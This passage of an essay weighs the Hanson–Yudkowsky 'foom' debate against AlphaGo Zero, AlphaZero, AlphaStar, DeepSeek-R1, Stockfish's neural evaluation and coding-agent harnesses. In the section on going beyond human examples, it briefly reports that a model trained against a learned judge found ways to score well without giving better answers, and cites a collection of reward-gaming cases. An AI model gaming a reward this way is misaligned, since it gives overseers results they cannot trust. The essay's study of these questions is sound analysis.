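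Between its two runs, AlphaGo Zero came closest to the AI Yudkowsky described, which rewrites its own memory algorithm. DeepMind used the network from the three-day run to tune the search settings for the 40-day run, so one product of the training loop helped improve the next version of the loop. But its researchers decided to do this tuning, and they used an ordinary optimisation method. They also decided to double the number of blocks in the network.

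The feedback that does exist would stop if the search found nothing better than the network's first suggestions. π would then equal p, and the network could learn nothing more from the search. Christiano described training as converging towards a fixed point of this kind. AlphaGo Zero may not have reached one, but it improved more slowly at higher levels. The small network passed AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours, while the large one, according to Epoch's table, took about 25 to 30 days to reach Master's rating. The large network also took longer over each move, so diminishing returns explain only part of the slowdown.

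None of this contradicts Yudkowsky, whose argument from speed relied on the absence of self-improvement. AlphaGo Zero is evidence of how quickly human researchers can advance in one domain with a good design and many chips, but not of what happens when the system being improved also does the research.

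## Whether AI must absorb accumulated human knowledge

AlphaGo Zero did without human games, and Yudkowsky made this the most prominent part of his case. Go players had developed opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and experts had taught them to children from an early age. The program used none of this. Set out step by step, Yudkowsky's argument is:

1. On Hanson's view, accumulated human knowledge is what stops AI from gaining ability quickly in many fields at once.
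2. AlphaGo Zero discarded the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated.
3. It then played better than the programs that had used that knowledge.
4. So accumulated human knowledge is a weak barrier to rapid gains.

He put the general lesson more bluntly: "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap."

The second step is accurate, except that DeepMind built in the rules and symmetries of the game. The third is true of the version that trained for 40 days, but DeepMind's experiments don't show how much of its strength came from training without human games. The program also rediscovered some professional corner sequences, so at least part of accumulated human skill was sound.

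In the 2011 debate that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson expected people to move much of the content in their heads into machines. But he doubted that better architecture could let one machine that knew hardly anything overtake everyone else in a few weeks. He compared minds to cities. If someone built a better-planned New York in the desert, few people would move there, because a city's quality depends mostly on how many people it has and the many specific things they do. In *Debating Yudkowsky* he described the AI he found implausible as one that "started out knowing almost nothing" and soon knew more than the rest of the world put together.

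Yudkowsky, who argued for foom, said in 2011 that it "does go out the window" if a machine can only use the sort of content that civilisation laboriously developed and has no way to generate it faster. AlphaGo Zero deserves some weight here because, when it overtook AlphaGo Lee, it showed that a machine could generate such content faster, at least in the very small domain of Go.

Yudkowsky expected Hanson to reply that Go is a special case, and he wrote out what that reply would have to assume:

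- The world contains many facts that are very hard to learn, even for an AI that can do centuries of human learning in three days.
- People have gathered these facts through centuries of culture.
- An AI can't absorb them quickly from people, even though people learn them from one another.

He called this a "world-wrecking assumption", meaning that the world ends if it is false, and proposed writing it down and watching for evidence against it. The suggestion was useful because the three claims are separate, and evidence can count against one without affecting the others.

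### Where AlphaGo Zero's knowledge came from

The rules of Go contain every fact a player needs, and a computer can apply them perfectly, so a program can try anything and learn the true result using only some computing time. Zvi, a commenter under Yudkowsky's essay, listed other convenient features. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, the number of possible moves is limited, and it's clear who has won. A Go program can also safely assume that its opponent will play like an expert. Zvi doubted that this assumption was safe in games with hidden information, such as poker, and wondered whether a program that had only played itself would be vulnerable to strategies it had taught itself not to use.

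AlphaGo Zero used this perfect practice ground to produce its own content. The main body of the 40-day network had about 46 million adjustable numbers, all initially random. Training changed these numbers and made the network the strongest Go player in the world. In Hanson's terms, the architecture stayed fixed and everything gained during training was content. AlphaGo Zero's skill therefore depends on an enormous amount of knowledge about Go, but that knowledge didn't come from people.

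The result does support the claim that a good learning method can produce content much faster than people do. If a human game takes an hour, two people would need about 560 years to play the run's 4.9 million games one after another. DeepMind played them in three days by running many fast games at once, and more machines would have shortened the run further. This doesn't work for every kind of knowledge, since a trial of a new crop, for example, takes a growing season however fast the experimenter thinks.

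Chess was the obvious next test because it has perfect rules and a long tradition of human study. Zvi expected the method to work there with almost no changes and thought its opening play would show whether past knowledge had any value. Another commenter, gjm, expected conventional chess programs to search far enough ahead to beat it on equal hardware. DeepMind's AlphaZero then beat Stockfish, one of the best conventional programs, after training for a day. But gjm pointed out that AlphaZero had roughly 5,000 times as much processing power in the match. At an assumed 20 Elo points per doubling, that much extra power would give Stockfish about 240 points, enough to score about 80%, slightly better than AlphaZero's actual result. The match showed that a program could reach the top level of chess without human games, but not that human chess knowledge was a handicap.

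### Five trillion human games

One commenter tried to measure how much more efficiently AlphaGo Zero had learned than humanity. The commenter assumed that a serious player plays two games a day for 60 years. About 60 million people play Go now, and doubling this allowed for everyone who had ever played:

- 2 games × 365 days × 60 years = about 44,000 games per player
- 44,000 games × 120 million players = about 5.25 × 10¹² games in all
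- 5.25 × 10¹² ÷ 5 million games of self-play = about 1 million

On these figures, the program learned Go about a million times more efficiently than historical civilisation did. The commenter called the numbers "very much back of the envelope".

The arithmetic is correct, but humanity didn't need five trillion games to produce one strong player. Most of them would have been amateur games that repeated mistakes thousands of people had already made, and the professionals who advanced the game never saw them. If twice as many beginners had taken up Go and taught nobody anything, AlphaGo Zero would be two million times more efficient by this method. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that everyone plays as much as a devotee. If the average player had played 100 games in a lifetime, the total would be 12 billion and the ratio about 2,400.

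It makes more sense to compare one learner with another. A professional reaches the top within a lifetime of about 44,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 5 million, about 114 times as many. The commenter also thought this figure was important, adding that "we should be really worried" if a new version needed only 44,000 games.

Counting games is a poor way to measure human learning. ChristianKl, a commenter who knew Go, replied that serious players also solve Go problems, discuss games and practise reading ahead. He doubted that someone learns much more from playing ten games in four hours than from playing one. AlphaGo Zero also read ahead, running 1,600 simulations for every move, or about 1.6 trillion over the three-day run at 200 moves per game. A person playing 44,000 games would have to consider around 180,000 positions at every turn to match that total.

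People need far fewer games and far less calculation than AlphaGo Zero, but they also start with books and teachers, which it lacked. Some of their advantage presumably comes from this teaching and some from the way human brains learn. The estimate can't separate the two, and Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about this same question of content and architecture.

### Learning from other people

Another commenter, entirelyuseless2, objected that most human knowledge isn't like Go. People who have never been to China can't work out facts about it from their own experience if they ignore everything others have said or written. The commenter argued that a general AI would likewise have to get most of its knowledge from human testimony.

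This is a good objection to treating Go as typical, but it concerns where knowledge comes from, and foom depends on how long knowledge takes to acquire. Historians needed a very long time to piece together the history of China, but a reader can learn its outline in a week. In 2011 Yudkowsky had described an AI that would take a lot of information off the Internet and absorb it very rapidly. His scenario required human knowledge to be easy to pick up, not useless, so his 2017 remark about accumulated skills went further than his argument needed.

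In another comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Peter McCluskey returned to why humans had outdone chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky attributed to architecture and Hanson to culture. McCluskey had become "substantially more confident" in Hanson's position over the previous two years because of *The Secret of Our Success*, in which Joseph Henrich argues that social learning was the key advantage that made humans diverge from other apes. According to McCluskey's summary, three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and beat them only at social learning. Adult humans do better than chimpanzees on many parts, though not all. McCluskey asked why, if humans have an important improvement in general intelligence, its effects are so hard to see at age three.

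The test results are some evidence against the view that the human brain is simply a better all-purpose problem solver. They are weaker evidence against the view that design matters, because a brain that is unusually good at learning from others is designed differently. Children also mature slowly, so a better learner could easily be behind at age three.

In 2011, Yudkowsky used the bonobo Kanzi, whom he called a chimpanzee, as evidence that exposure to culture isn't enough. As an infant, Kanzi picked up skills that researchers were trying to teach his mother, and he grew up surrounded by people, but he didn't become a scientist. Hanson explained such cases by saying that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. He thought humans passed this threshold because language made their culture more precise and portable, while free hands and wider ranges gave them more use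 for it.

AlphaGo Zero can't settle this argument because it didn't learn from people. Later AI systems are better evidence because some of them learned from people and others didn't.

### StarCraft and Dota

StarCraft II is a science-fiction war game in which players gather resources, build armies and see only part of the map. At each step there are about 10²⁶ possible actions. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues described how DeepMind trained a program called AlphaStar to play it. They first trained it to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. It then improved by playing against a "league" of other versions of itself. During this stage they penalised it for departing from the choices of the network trained to imitate people, and sometimes rewarded it for following building plans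 taken from human games.

They did this because good strategies in StarCraft are hard to find by accident. If a program that fights well with ground units tries building aircraft, it will use them badly at first and lose more often, so its training will push it back to ground units. Using an air force well takes thousands of suitable decisions in a row, and Vinyals and colleagues thought a program was highly unlikely to stumble on them. AlphaStar learned from human games which strategies were worth practising.

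They tested how much this mattered in a simplified version of the task, with one map, one pairing of the game's three races and a limited amount of training:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then league play | 1,020 |
| Same, plus the penalty for departing from human choices | 1,400 |
| Same, plus rewards for following human building plans | 1,540 |

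On a scale where a player that does nothing scores 0, the program that had no human data scored below the game's easiest built-in opponent, which scored 418. A program that used human games only as a starting point scored 84 points higher than imitation alone, and continued guidance from them during league play added another 520. A longer run without human data might have done better, but the experiment doesn't suggest that this would have been easy.

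AlphaStar could exceed the level of the people it had copied. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked human players, and league training raised it above 99.8%, which placed it among the best players but not clearly above all of them. Nobody knows whether the penalty that kept it close to human play also limited its skill.

At least one later review of the foom debate listed both AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for the team game Dota 2, as programs that needed human games to get started. This is wrong about OpenAI Five. According to OpenAI, it started with random parameters and learned entirely from self-play, without human replays. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, two games to none.

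OpenAI did put human knowledge into the program in other ways. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) explained in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the reward depended on things like collecting resources and characters dying, as well as on winning. Team members chose these signals based on their familiarity with the game and found them important for successful training. They also wrote fixed rules for the order in which characters buy items and acquire abilities, although they thought the program could eventually have done better without them. The program supported only 17 of the game's 117 characters.

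Even with this help, OpenAI Five needed about 45,000 years of practice, by OpenAI's count. Ten thousand hours of human practice is a little over one year, so the program had roughly 40,000 times as much.

More recently, self-play has succeeded with even less human help in a strategy game with hidden information. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program on an online war game much simpler than StarCraft, using no human games and rewarding it only for winning. After a week of training on four GPUs, it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Zvi had worried that self-play would leave programs open to exploitation in such games, but neither player found a way to beat this one regularly. The program could train on so little hardware because the researchers had built a simulator that runs at over 40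 million frames per second on one GPU.

Driving has been another test of how far practice can replace human examples. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested simulated drivers trained by self-play on different numbers of road maps, sometimes with a small amount of recorded human driving. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving raised one of the scores from 0.598 to 0.722, while adding three hours raised it only to 0.658. Self-play alone on 50,000 maps reached 0.908, so more varied practice improved the score more than human data did.

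### Starting from human text

No simulator covers most of what people know. For general knowledge, the best approach so far has been to train a language model, a program that learns to predict text, on a huge amount of human writing. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3-Base on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages and e-books. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words per minute, a person reading day and night would need about 84,000 years to read it all.

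Hanson deserves some credit, since he expected vast content and computing power to matter most, and language models have both. But these models are also evidence against part of the assumption that Yudkowsky wrote down in 2017, that an AI couldn't absorb human knowledge quickly. Training a language model takes weeks or months, and by the end it has taken in more writing than a thousand people could read in their lives. These systems needed human knowledge but could acquire it quickly, at least where people had written it down. That doesn't necessarily let one project get ahead, since other projects can collect much of the same text.

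DeepSeek's next experiment was closer to AlphaGo Zero. To make a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its researchers took the base model and trained it to solve problems without showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and an automatic checker rewarded those that were correct and in the required format. The training then made each answer more or less likely according to its "advantage":

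A = (reward − mean reward of the 16 answers) / standard deviation of the 16 rewards

For example, if 4 of the 16 answers are correct and we ignore the reward for format, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. A correct answer then has an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one about −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to reason in the ways that led to correct answers.

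R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. This is coincidentally close to the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run.

The formula shows why R1-Zero still needed human text. If all 16 answers to a question are wrong, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model with a 15.6% chance of solving a problem has a 93% chance of getting it right at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.844¹⁶), but a model with random parameters would write meaningless strings of tokens and practically never get anything right. Every game of Go has a winner, so AlphaGo Zero had something to learn from the beginning. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly explains that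 the base model had been trained on a lot of mathematics and code, so it could produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to choose among. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) is therefore wrong to say that DeepSeek trained R1 from a randomly initialised base. The error matters because it implies that R1, like AlphaGo Zero, started without human knowledge.

### Going beyond the examples

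A system that needs human content to start may still surpass the people who produced it, and may even do better with fewer human examples to follow. DeepSeek's researchers found R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, partly because it mixed English and Chinese, so they made another version that first learned from a few thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational style. Its score on a test of following instructions rose from 46.6 to 71.7, but its score on the American competition fell from 77.9% to 59.0%, and on a Chinese one from 88.1% to 58.0%. The researchers blamed these drops on the small number of examples. After more rounds of training, the final R1 scored 79.8% on the American competition, but its 78.8% on the Chinese one was still below R1-Zero's score.

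They also suggested that, more generally, human solutions can hold a model back because people often leave out steps such as reflecting on an answer and checking it. Similarly, in Go, the network that learned by imitation predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, however, R1-Zero had already learned from trillions of words of human writing.

R1-Zero also relied on people for its questions and their correct answers. Other projects have tried to remove this dependence. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* describes Absolute Zero, a 2025 system in which a model invents its own tasks, runs code to check the answers and trains on the results. In Language Self-Play, one model alternates between setting problems and solving them. Both began with models that had already learned from human text. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero research, and Richard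 Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that progress from human data was approaching a limit in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that AI agents should learn mainly from their own interactions with the world.

These methods need a reliable way to check results. *Hallucination Self-Play* (2026), which attempts to extend self-play to detecting false statements by AI systems, notes that most earlier work was limited to code and mathematics because automatic checkers exist there. DeepSeek's researchers had no such checker for tasks like writing. They could train a second model to judge the answers, but with longer training the first model tended to find ways to score well without giving better answers. For these tasks they used human annotations and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. *AI Finds A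 Way* (2026) collects cases in which programs found strategies that no human had thought of, and others in which they earned a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

Yudkowsky's imagined opponent can still claim that some facts are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks. This is plausible where only slow experiments or human judgement can check an answer. AlphaGo Zero is not evidence against it, because a program can check the result of a Go game exactly and with very little computation.

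## Whether one simple method says anything about general intelligence

In his LessWrong reply of 22 October 2017, Hanson accepted that AlphaGo Zero was a real achievement but objected to generalizing from one board game to intelligence in general. He thought a foom had to cover a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy. AI had often advanced quickly in narrow domains, but he thought progress averaged over all domains had been slow enough to put human-level AI centuries away.

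### One more tool

Hanson argued that computer scientists have already found many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks. A sorting program puts a long list in order faster than any person. Linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, makes better predictions than people do and needs little more than a standard operation on tables of numbers. Programmers have had such tools for decades, and all of them together haven't produced anything close to AGI. Hanson counted AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and expected researchers to find more. He doubted that it was the last tool anyone would need, "or even remotely close to the last".

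Hanson also explained what he had meant by playing down architecture. Architecture can matter a lot in a single simple tool, so DeepMind's gains from a better network design don't contradict him. But programmers solve most problems by combining many tools, and their main difficulty is usually managing the complexity of the combination. Hanson argued that in such systems, architecture matters much less than a large amount of detail.

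Hanson also described the opposing view that, once people have enough good simple tools, a few obvious combinations might do nearly every job in the economy as well as a human, and the team that finds the last missing tool might foom. He disagreed but admitted that neither view was easy to prove wrong. He thought the best evidence would be the actual complexity of systems with broad abilities, arguably including the human brain. Until artificial systems of this kind existed, he suggested studying how complex the strongest and broadest available systems were.

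In April 2016, Hanson discussed the brain with staff of Open Philanthropy, a foundation that was investigating the risks of advanced AI. According to the notes, *A conversation with Professor Robin Hanson, April 20, 2016* (2016), he believed that the brain consists of many modules with different structures and that a single mental task may use many of them. The more modules there are, the less improving one of them helps. If a task spends equal time in each of 20 modules, making one instantaneous would speed up the whole task by only about 5% (1 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.05). With two modules, the same improvement would double the speed.

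Hanson gave economies, ecosystems and large software systems as examples of complex things that improve mostly through many small changes. Google's software, for instance, gave the company a big advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world economy. He also suspected that young AI researchers tended to think their field's problems were nearly solved.

The foundation's staff had in mind another possibility, that a few insights might enable an AI to learn very quickly how to improve at many things. The finished AI might be extremely complicated, but a small set of learning algorithms would have produced it. I think this is the best reply to the argument from modules, because a mind with many parts might take only a few ideas to grow. AlphaGo Zero is a small example, since DeepMind wrote a fairly short training recipe that set about 46 million parameters.

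Commenters under Hanson's 2017 reply also argued about modules. One pointed out that humans didn't evolve separate modules for physics, chemistry and computer science. Those abilities came along with others that evolution had selected for, so the commenter expected general reasoning to bring them all at about the same time. Another replied that this misdescribes the modular view, in which modules are like a screwdriver and a saw, each useful for many jobs, rather than a separate tool for building each kind of furniture. This picture is more plausible than one module per profession, but it doesn't clearly help Hanson. If most jobs need a screwdriver, someone who has every other tool can suddenly do a lot more after getting one.

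### What counts as simple

The most direct objection to Hanson was that AlphaGo Zero had replaced the complicated combinations of hand-made parts that earlier chess and Go programs used to capture the structure of the game, and that it needed very little specific to Go. One commenter called it an instance of "complex details being removed to improve performance". Hanson answered that he saw this as going from N simple general tools to N + 1. The commenter replied that tools can differ in several ways, but Hanson didn't accept that this one gave a bigger advantage on a wider range of tasks than earlier tools had. He had a good case in October 2017, because programmers used earlier tools such as sorting almost everywhere, while AlphaGo Zero had mastered one game.

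Another commenter complained that nobody had defined "simple" or "complex". The neural networks that recognise images are complicated compared with linear regression, and AlphaGo Zero is complicated compared with those networks. The commenter wrote that people should stop using those words if the missing technique is always "more complex and more specific than whatever Deepmind just implemented".

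Several people tried to find a measure of complexity. Counting parts doesn't work. One commenter noted that a bucket of water has about 6 × 10²⁶ hydrogen bonds, far more than the brain has connections, yet nobody thinks the water is more complex in any useful sense. The size of the compiled program is a better measure, but it leaves out what the program learns from data. Unless the measure also counts data, anyone could call a tiny interpreter "the program" and hide all the complexity in what it reads. The commenter who raised this problem suggested giving less weight to data that is simple and easy to get, so self-play data would count least.

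Estimates of the brain's complexity have the same problem. One commenter said that the human genome is only about 770 megabytes and guessed that the code for a general AI could be much smaller, since humans share 98.8% of their genome with chimpanzees. That inference is weak because chimpanzees have brains too, so much of what human intelligence requires may be in the shared part. Another commenter doubted that the genome holds everything needed to build a person, since the process also takes a womb and a lot of biochemistry. Some of the necessary information could be there instead of in the genome.

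By these measures AlphaGo Zero can look simple or complex, depending on whether one counts what it learned. If each of its 46 million numbers takes four bytes, the trained network occupies about 184 megabytes, roughly a quarter of the size of the genome. The untrained program and the rules of Go need only a tiny fraction of that. The smaller figure is the relevant one for Hanson's claim about architecture, which concerns how hard such a system is to invent. His claim about content concerns how much the system has to learn, so the larger figure applies there.

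A commenter who leaned towards Hanson said he would be pushed the other way by a fairly confident scientific consensus that the brain is simple and uniform after all, or by long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson called this a reasonable statement of the most relevant evidence. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, he said he would also be influenced by big, lumpy innovations that greatly improved a system's performance, and by important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates.

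For AI, the trend would have to repeat at higher and higher levels. Researchers would adjust some part of a system by hand, and then somebody would find a way for the system to learn that part. AlphaGo Zero did this for Go strategy. The commenter thought it might belong to such a trend, but that a single example was weak evidence of one. Alternatively, it might be the easy first use of a technology that had just become practical, and further progress would require the usual accumulation of parts and special cases.

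### How far one result should move a belief

In probability theory, the likelihood ratio is a standard measure of how much a result favours one view over another. It is the chance of the result if the first view is true, divided by its chance if the second is true. Multiplying the odds someone gave the first view over the second beforehand by this ratio gives the odds they should have afterwards.

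Suppose, for illustration, that tools as impressive as AlphaGo Zero arrive with a chance of 20% per year on Yudkowsky's view and 10% per year on Hanson's. If one arrives this year, after five years with none, the evidence is:

- The arrival: 0.20 ÷ 0.10 = 2
- Five empty years: (0.80 ÷ 0.90)⁵ ≈ 0.55
- Together: 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1.1

The arrival alone favours Yudkowsky by 2:1, but the evidence from all six years favours him by only about 1.1:1. A person who started 25% confident in his view would move to 40% after counting only the arrival, and to 27% after counting everything. With one more empty year, the evidence would be almost exactly neutral.

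In the comments, Hanson compared AlphaGo Zero with a big terror attack. An attack is evidence that attacks have become more frequent or more harmful, but every day without one is slight evidence of the opposite. Even if nothing has changed, a big attack should happen occasionally. He argued that the day someone finds a big new tool is similarly weak evidence that big tools will matter more in future, and that "the whole recent history" may favor neither conclusion.

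This rule for weighing evidence is correct, but the answer depends on what counts as an arrival. One commenter thought AlphaGo Zero was more like the third or fourth success in a row, because neural networks had already transformed image recognition and learned to play Atari games. Three arrivals and three empty years would give 2³ × (0.80 ÷ 0.90)³ ≈ 5.6, which is substantial evidence. Hanson could reply that these successes were uses of one tool and so count as one arrival, although a tool with so many uses is also a better candidate for the basis of a general system.

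The 20% and 10% figures also favor Yudkowsky. Hanson's main claim was that simple tools won't be enough for general ability, however many people find. If he expected them to arrive as often as Yudkowsky did, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and AlphaGo Zero wouldn't be evidence for either side. Yudkowsky might reasonably object that this makes Hanson's view hard to test. But Hanson had already limited his claim to general ability after their 2011 debate, so he didn't add that limit to explain away AlphaGo Zero.

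Yudkowsky's two descriptions of the result imply very different likelihood ratios. "An element of evidence" would fit a ratio of 2:1 or even 1.1:1. "Nothing like the Hansonian hypothesis" would need a much higher ratio, perhaps 20:1 or more, so the Hansonian view would have to make a program like AlphaGo Zero very unlikely. The view Hanson set out in his reply doesn't do that. The version Yudkowsky remembered, in which adapting AI to any domain takes many components from many companies, comes closer. I think only the weaker wording was justified.

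### Chess and shogi

AlphaGo Zero's method would be better evidence about general intelligence if it worked on many kinds of problem. Within two months, DeepMind tested it on chess and shogi. To make AlphaZero, it removed the parts that depended on Go and added a way to handle draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* explains that chess suits the network less well than Go does. The network is designed to detect local patterns that mean the same thing everywhere on the board, but a pawn's moves depend on where it stands, and a queen can cross the board in one move. Even so, DeepMind used the same network architecture and search settings for all three games. It changed only the amount of random noise that encourages exploration, which it scaled to the typical number of legal moves.

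Stockfish, the conventional chess program that AlphaZero faced, was a good example of the complicated software Hanson had described. It had several components that AlphaZero lacked. It scored positions by adding up hand-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety, with weights that its developers had tuned. It looked ahead with alpha-beta search, which skips any line of play that provably can't affect the choice of move. Dozens of further rules, many specific to chess, determined which moves it examined first and which it ignored. It could also consult a book of openings and a table of perfect endgame moves.

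| Match in 2017 | AlphaZero wins | Draws | AlphaZero losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, against Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi, against Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go, against the three-day AlphaGo Zero | 60 | – | 40 |

According to the chess news site chess24, critics of the chess match said that DeepMind had given Stockfish too little memory and an unusual number of processor cores, and that a fixed minute per move had stopped it from managing its own time. DeepMind then played a longer match of 1,000 games, with three hours per side plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on 44 cores as in the world computer championship. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *AlphaZero*, 2018). Counting draws as half a point, it scored 57.5%, down from 64% in the first match.

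gjm objected that AlphaZero's roughly 5,000-fold advantage in processing power could explain its win, and a fairer match didn't resolve that objection. In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, gjm had tentatively concluded that the best size of neural network for computer chess might still be zero.

DeepMind's later tests weaken this explanation but don't rule it out. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues found that AlphaZero still beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. That cuts AlphaZero's advantage from gjm's figure of 5,000-fold to 500-fold, which would still be worth about 180 points at 20 Elo points per doubling. But the comparison is partly artificial, because Stockfish can't run on AlphaZero's chips, and being able to use a lot of arithmetic is one of the advantages of a neural network.

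DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each game, so the one that beat Stockfish at chess couldn't play shogi. Chess, shogi and Go all have exact rules, no hidden information and a clear result. AlphaGo Zero had learned only Go, whereas AlphaZero showed that one learning method can produce several specialists, though that is still far from a single system that can do many jobs.

### What happened to Stockfish

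Work by Stockfish's developers settled gjm's question. On equal hardware, a chess program evidently plays better with a small neural network than without one. The developers had already improved Stockfish by conventional means, and by their own tests Stockfish 11 was 150 Elo points stronger than the version that had lost to AlphaZero. In August 2020 they added a small neural network to judge positions, borrowing the design from shogi programs. Only part of this network needs recalculating after a move, so it runs quickly on an ordinary processor. They trained it to predict the scores Stockfish gave after searching a position to moderate depth, much as AlphaGo Zero's network learned from its own search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that in a 60,000-game test against the old, handcrafted evaluation, the new version won 24,193 games, lost 8,543 and drew 27,264, a gain of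 about 93 Elo points.

Over the next few years, Stockfish's developers relied more on learned evaluation. They trained Stockfish 14's network partly on billions of positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built on AlphaZero's method. In Stockfish 16.1 they replaced the last of the handcrafted evaluation, which had contained most of the program's human knowledge about what makes a position good.

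But the whole program did not become simple. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, and its developers continue to refine it. In Stockfish 18, released in 2026, they gave the network special inputs that mark which pieces are under threat, and adjusted its judgements according to patterns that turn up during the search. Stockfish 19, also from 2026, has new inputs for pairs of pawns, fewer threat inputs, and training on hundreds of billions of positions that a Leela network had rescored. Each of these two releases gained up to about 45 points over the one before. (In Go, KataGo also advanced through many small improvements.)

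The combination has beaten the purer approach. Chessdom's *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time* reports a score of 57.5 to 42.5 against Leela in Season 28 of the Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish then beat a program called Reckless in the next season's final, its twelfth season title in a row, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. Hanson's account would predict roughly this outcome, in which a powerful simple tool appeared and the strongest program came to use it along with many others. Yudkowsky's side can point out that the tool did more for chess than an ordinary component would, since it took over all of the evaluation and also supplied the training data. We can't infer from either point how many tools general ability needs, because all of this happened within one game.

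### How simple the general systems are

Language models come much closer to the broad systems whose complexity Hanson wanted to measure. One network can write code, translate and answer questions about history, with no separate training run for each task. After rereading Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo commented that much of it applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language models of 2019 and 2020. He said they used an off-the-shelf design, the transformer, and a huge amount of computing power, and beat many kinds of more specialised programs without extra training. GPT-3 improved a lot on GPT-2 mainly by being bigger. Kokotajlo admitted that GPT-3 didn't beat the best specialised system on many tasks, but expected it to be far ahead on a broad collection of them.

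This is very close to the evidence Hanson had accepted as relevant, since ability rose across many tasks while the design stayed almost the same. It counts against him more than AlphaGo Zero does, because a specialist program with a simple design fits his view, but he had expected breadth in particular to require complicated combinations of tools.

Later models are harder to judge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has described GPT-4 as a hundred small improvements on GPT-3 rather than a few big ones, which sounds like Hanson's account of innovation. But some of those improvements may have let the same basic method run on more chips, which wouldn't show that the method itself was missing many parts. The training of DeepSeek's R1 was more elaborate than predicting text, but it had few stages compared with the range of things the model can do.

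The parts of the software around a model are easier to count. An AI agent consists of a model and a "harness", the program that gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it chooses, and returns the results. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined about four million lines of source code from eleven harnesses, mostly for programming. They found the same seven subsystems in all eleven, including a loop that alternates between thinking and acting, a set of tools, memory management, and safety controls.

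Some of these programs are very large. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source of its coding agent, Claude Code, which *SDAD* (2026) puts at roughly 512,000 lines. Others are much smaller, such as Mini-SWE-Agent, whose core is about 100 lines long. Its only tool is the command line, and it keeps its whole history as a growing list of messages. According to Barbaste and colleagues, its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real software problems, are in the same range as those of systems about a thousand times its size. Developers reported these scores themselves, using different models on different dates, so the scores don't isolate the effect of the harness.

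Better-controlled comparisons also show that the harness adds little ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", roughly the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares commercial harnesses with METR's own general-purpose ones. With Anthropic's model Opus 4.5, METR tested Claude Code against ReAct, a bare loop in which the model acts, sees the result and repeats. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex beat METR's harness in 14.5% of them. Neither difference was statistically significant.

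Caution is warranted because the commercial harnesses are mostly for people who check on the agent as it works, while METR ran its tasks with no one present. METR also called its own adaptations of the harnesses rough around the edges. However, giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed its time horizon.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a similar pattern when they held the model fixed and changed the harness. The share of tasks solved differed by at most eight percentage points, but tokens per solved task differed by up to 40 times, so the choice of harness matters a great deal for cost. Barbaste and colleagues likewise found that the production systems' extra code goes mainly into things like safety, error recovery, cost management and room for extensions.

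The complexity Hanson described would most naturally appear in the harness, where engineers combine a general tool with everything else. If broad ability depended on many hand-made parts, removing nearly all of them should have greatly reduced performance. These results therefore favour Yudkowsky on this point, at least for programming, the only area they cover.

The 100 lines don't include everything the agent uses. Through the command line, Mini-SWE-Agent can run compilers, search programs and testing tools that programmers have written over decades. It also depends on a model with a vast number of learned parameters, which acquired most of its knowledge from human writing. Hanson could fairly count all of that as content, and as a complex combination of tools. But he can't easily explain why people had to design so little to connect it.

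## Whether one laboratory can get far ahead of the rest

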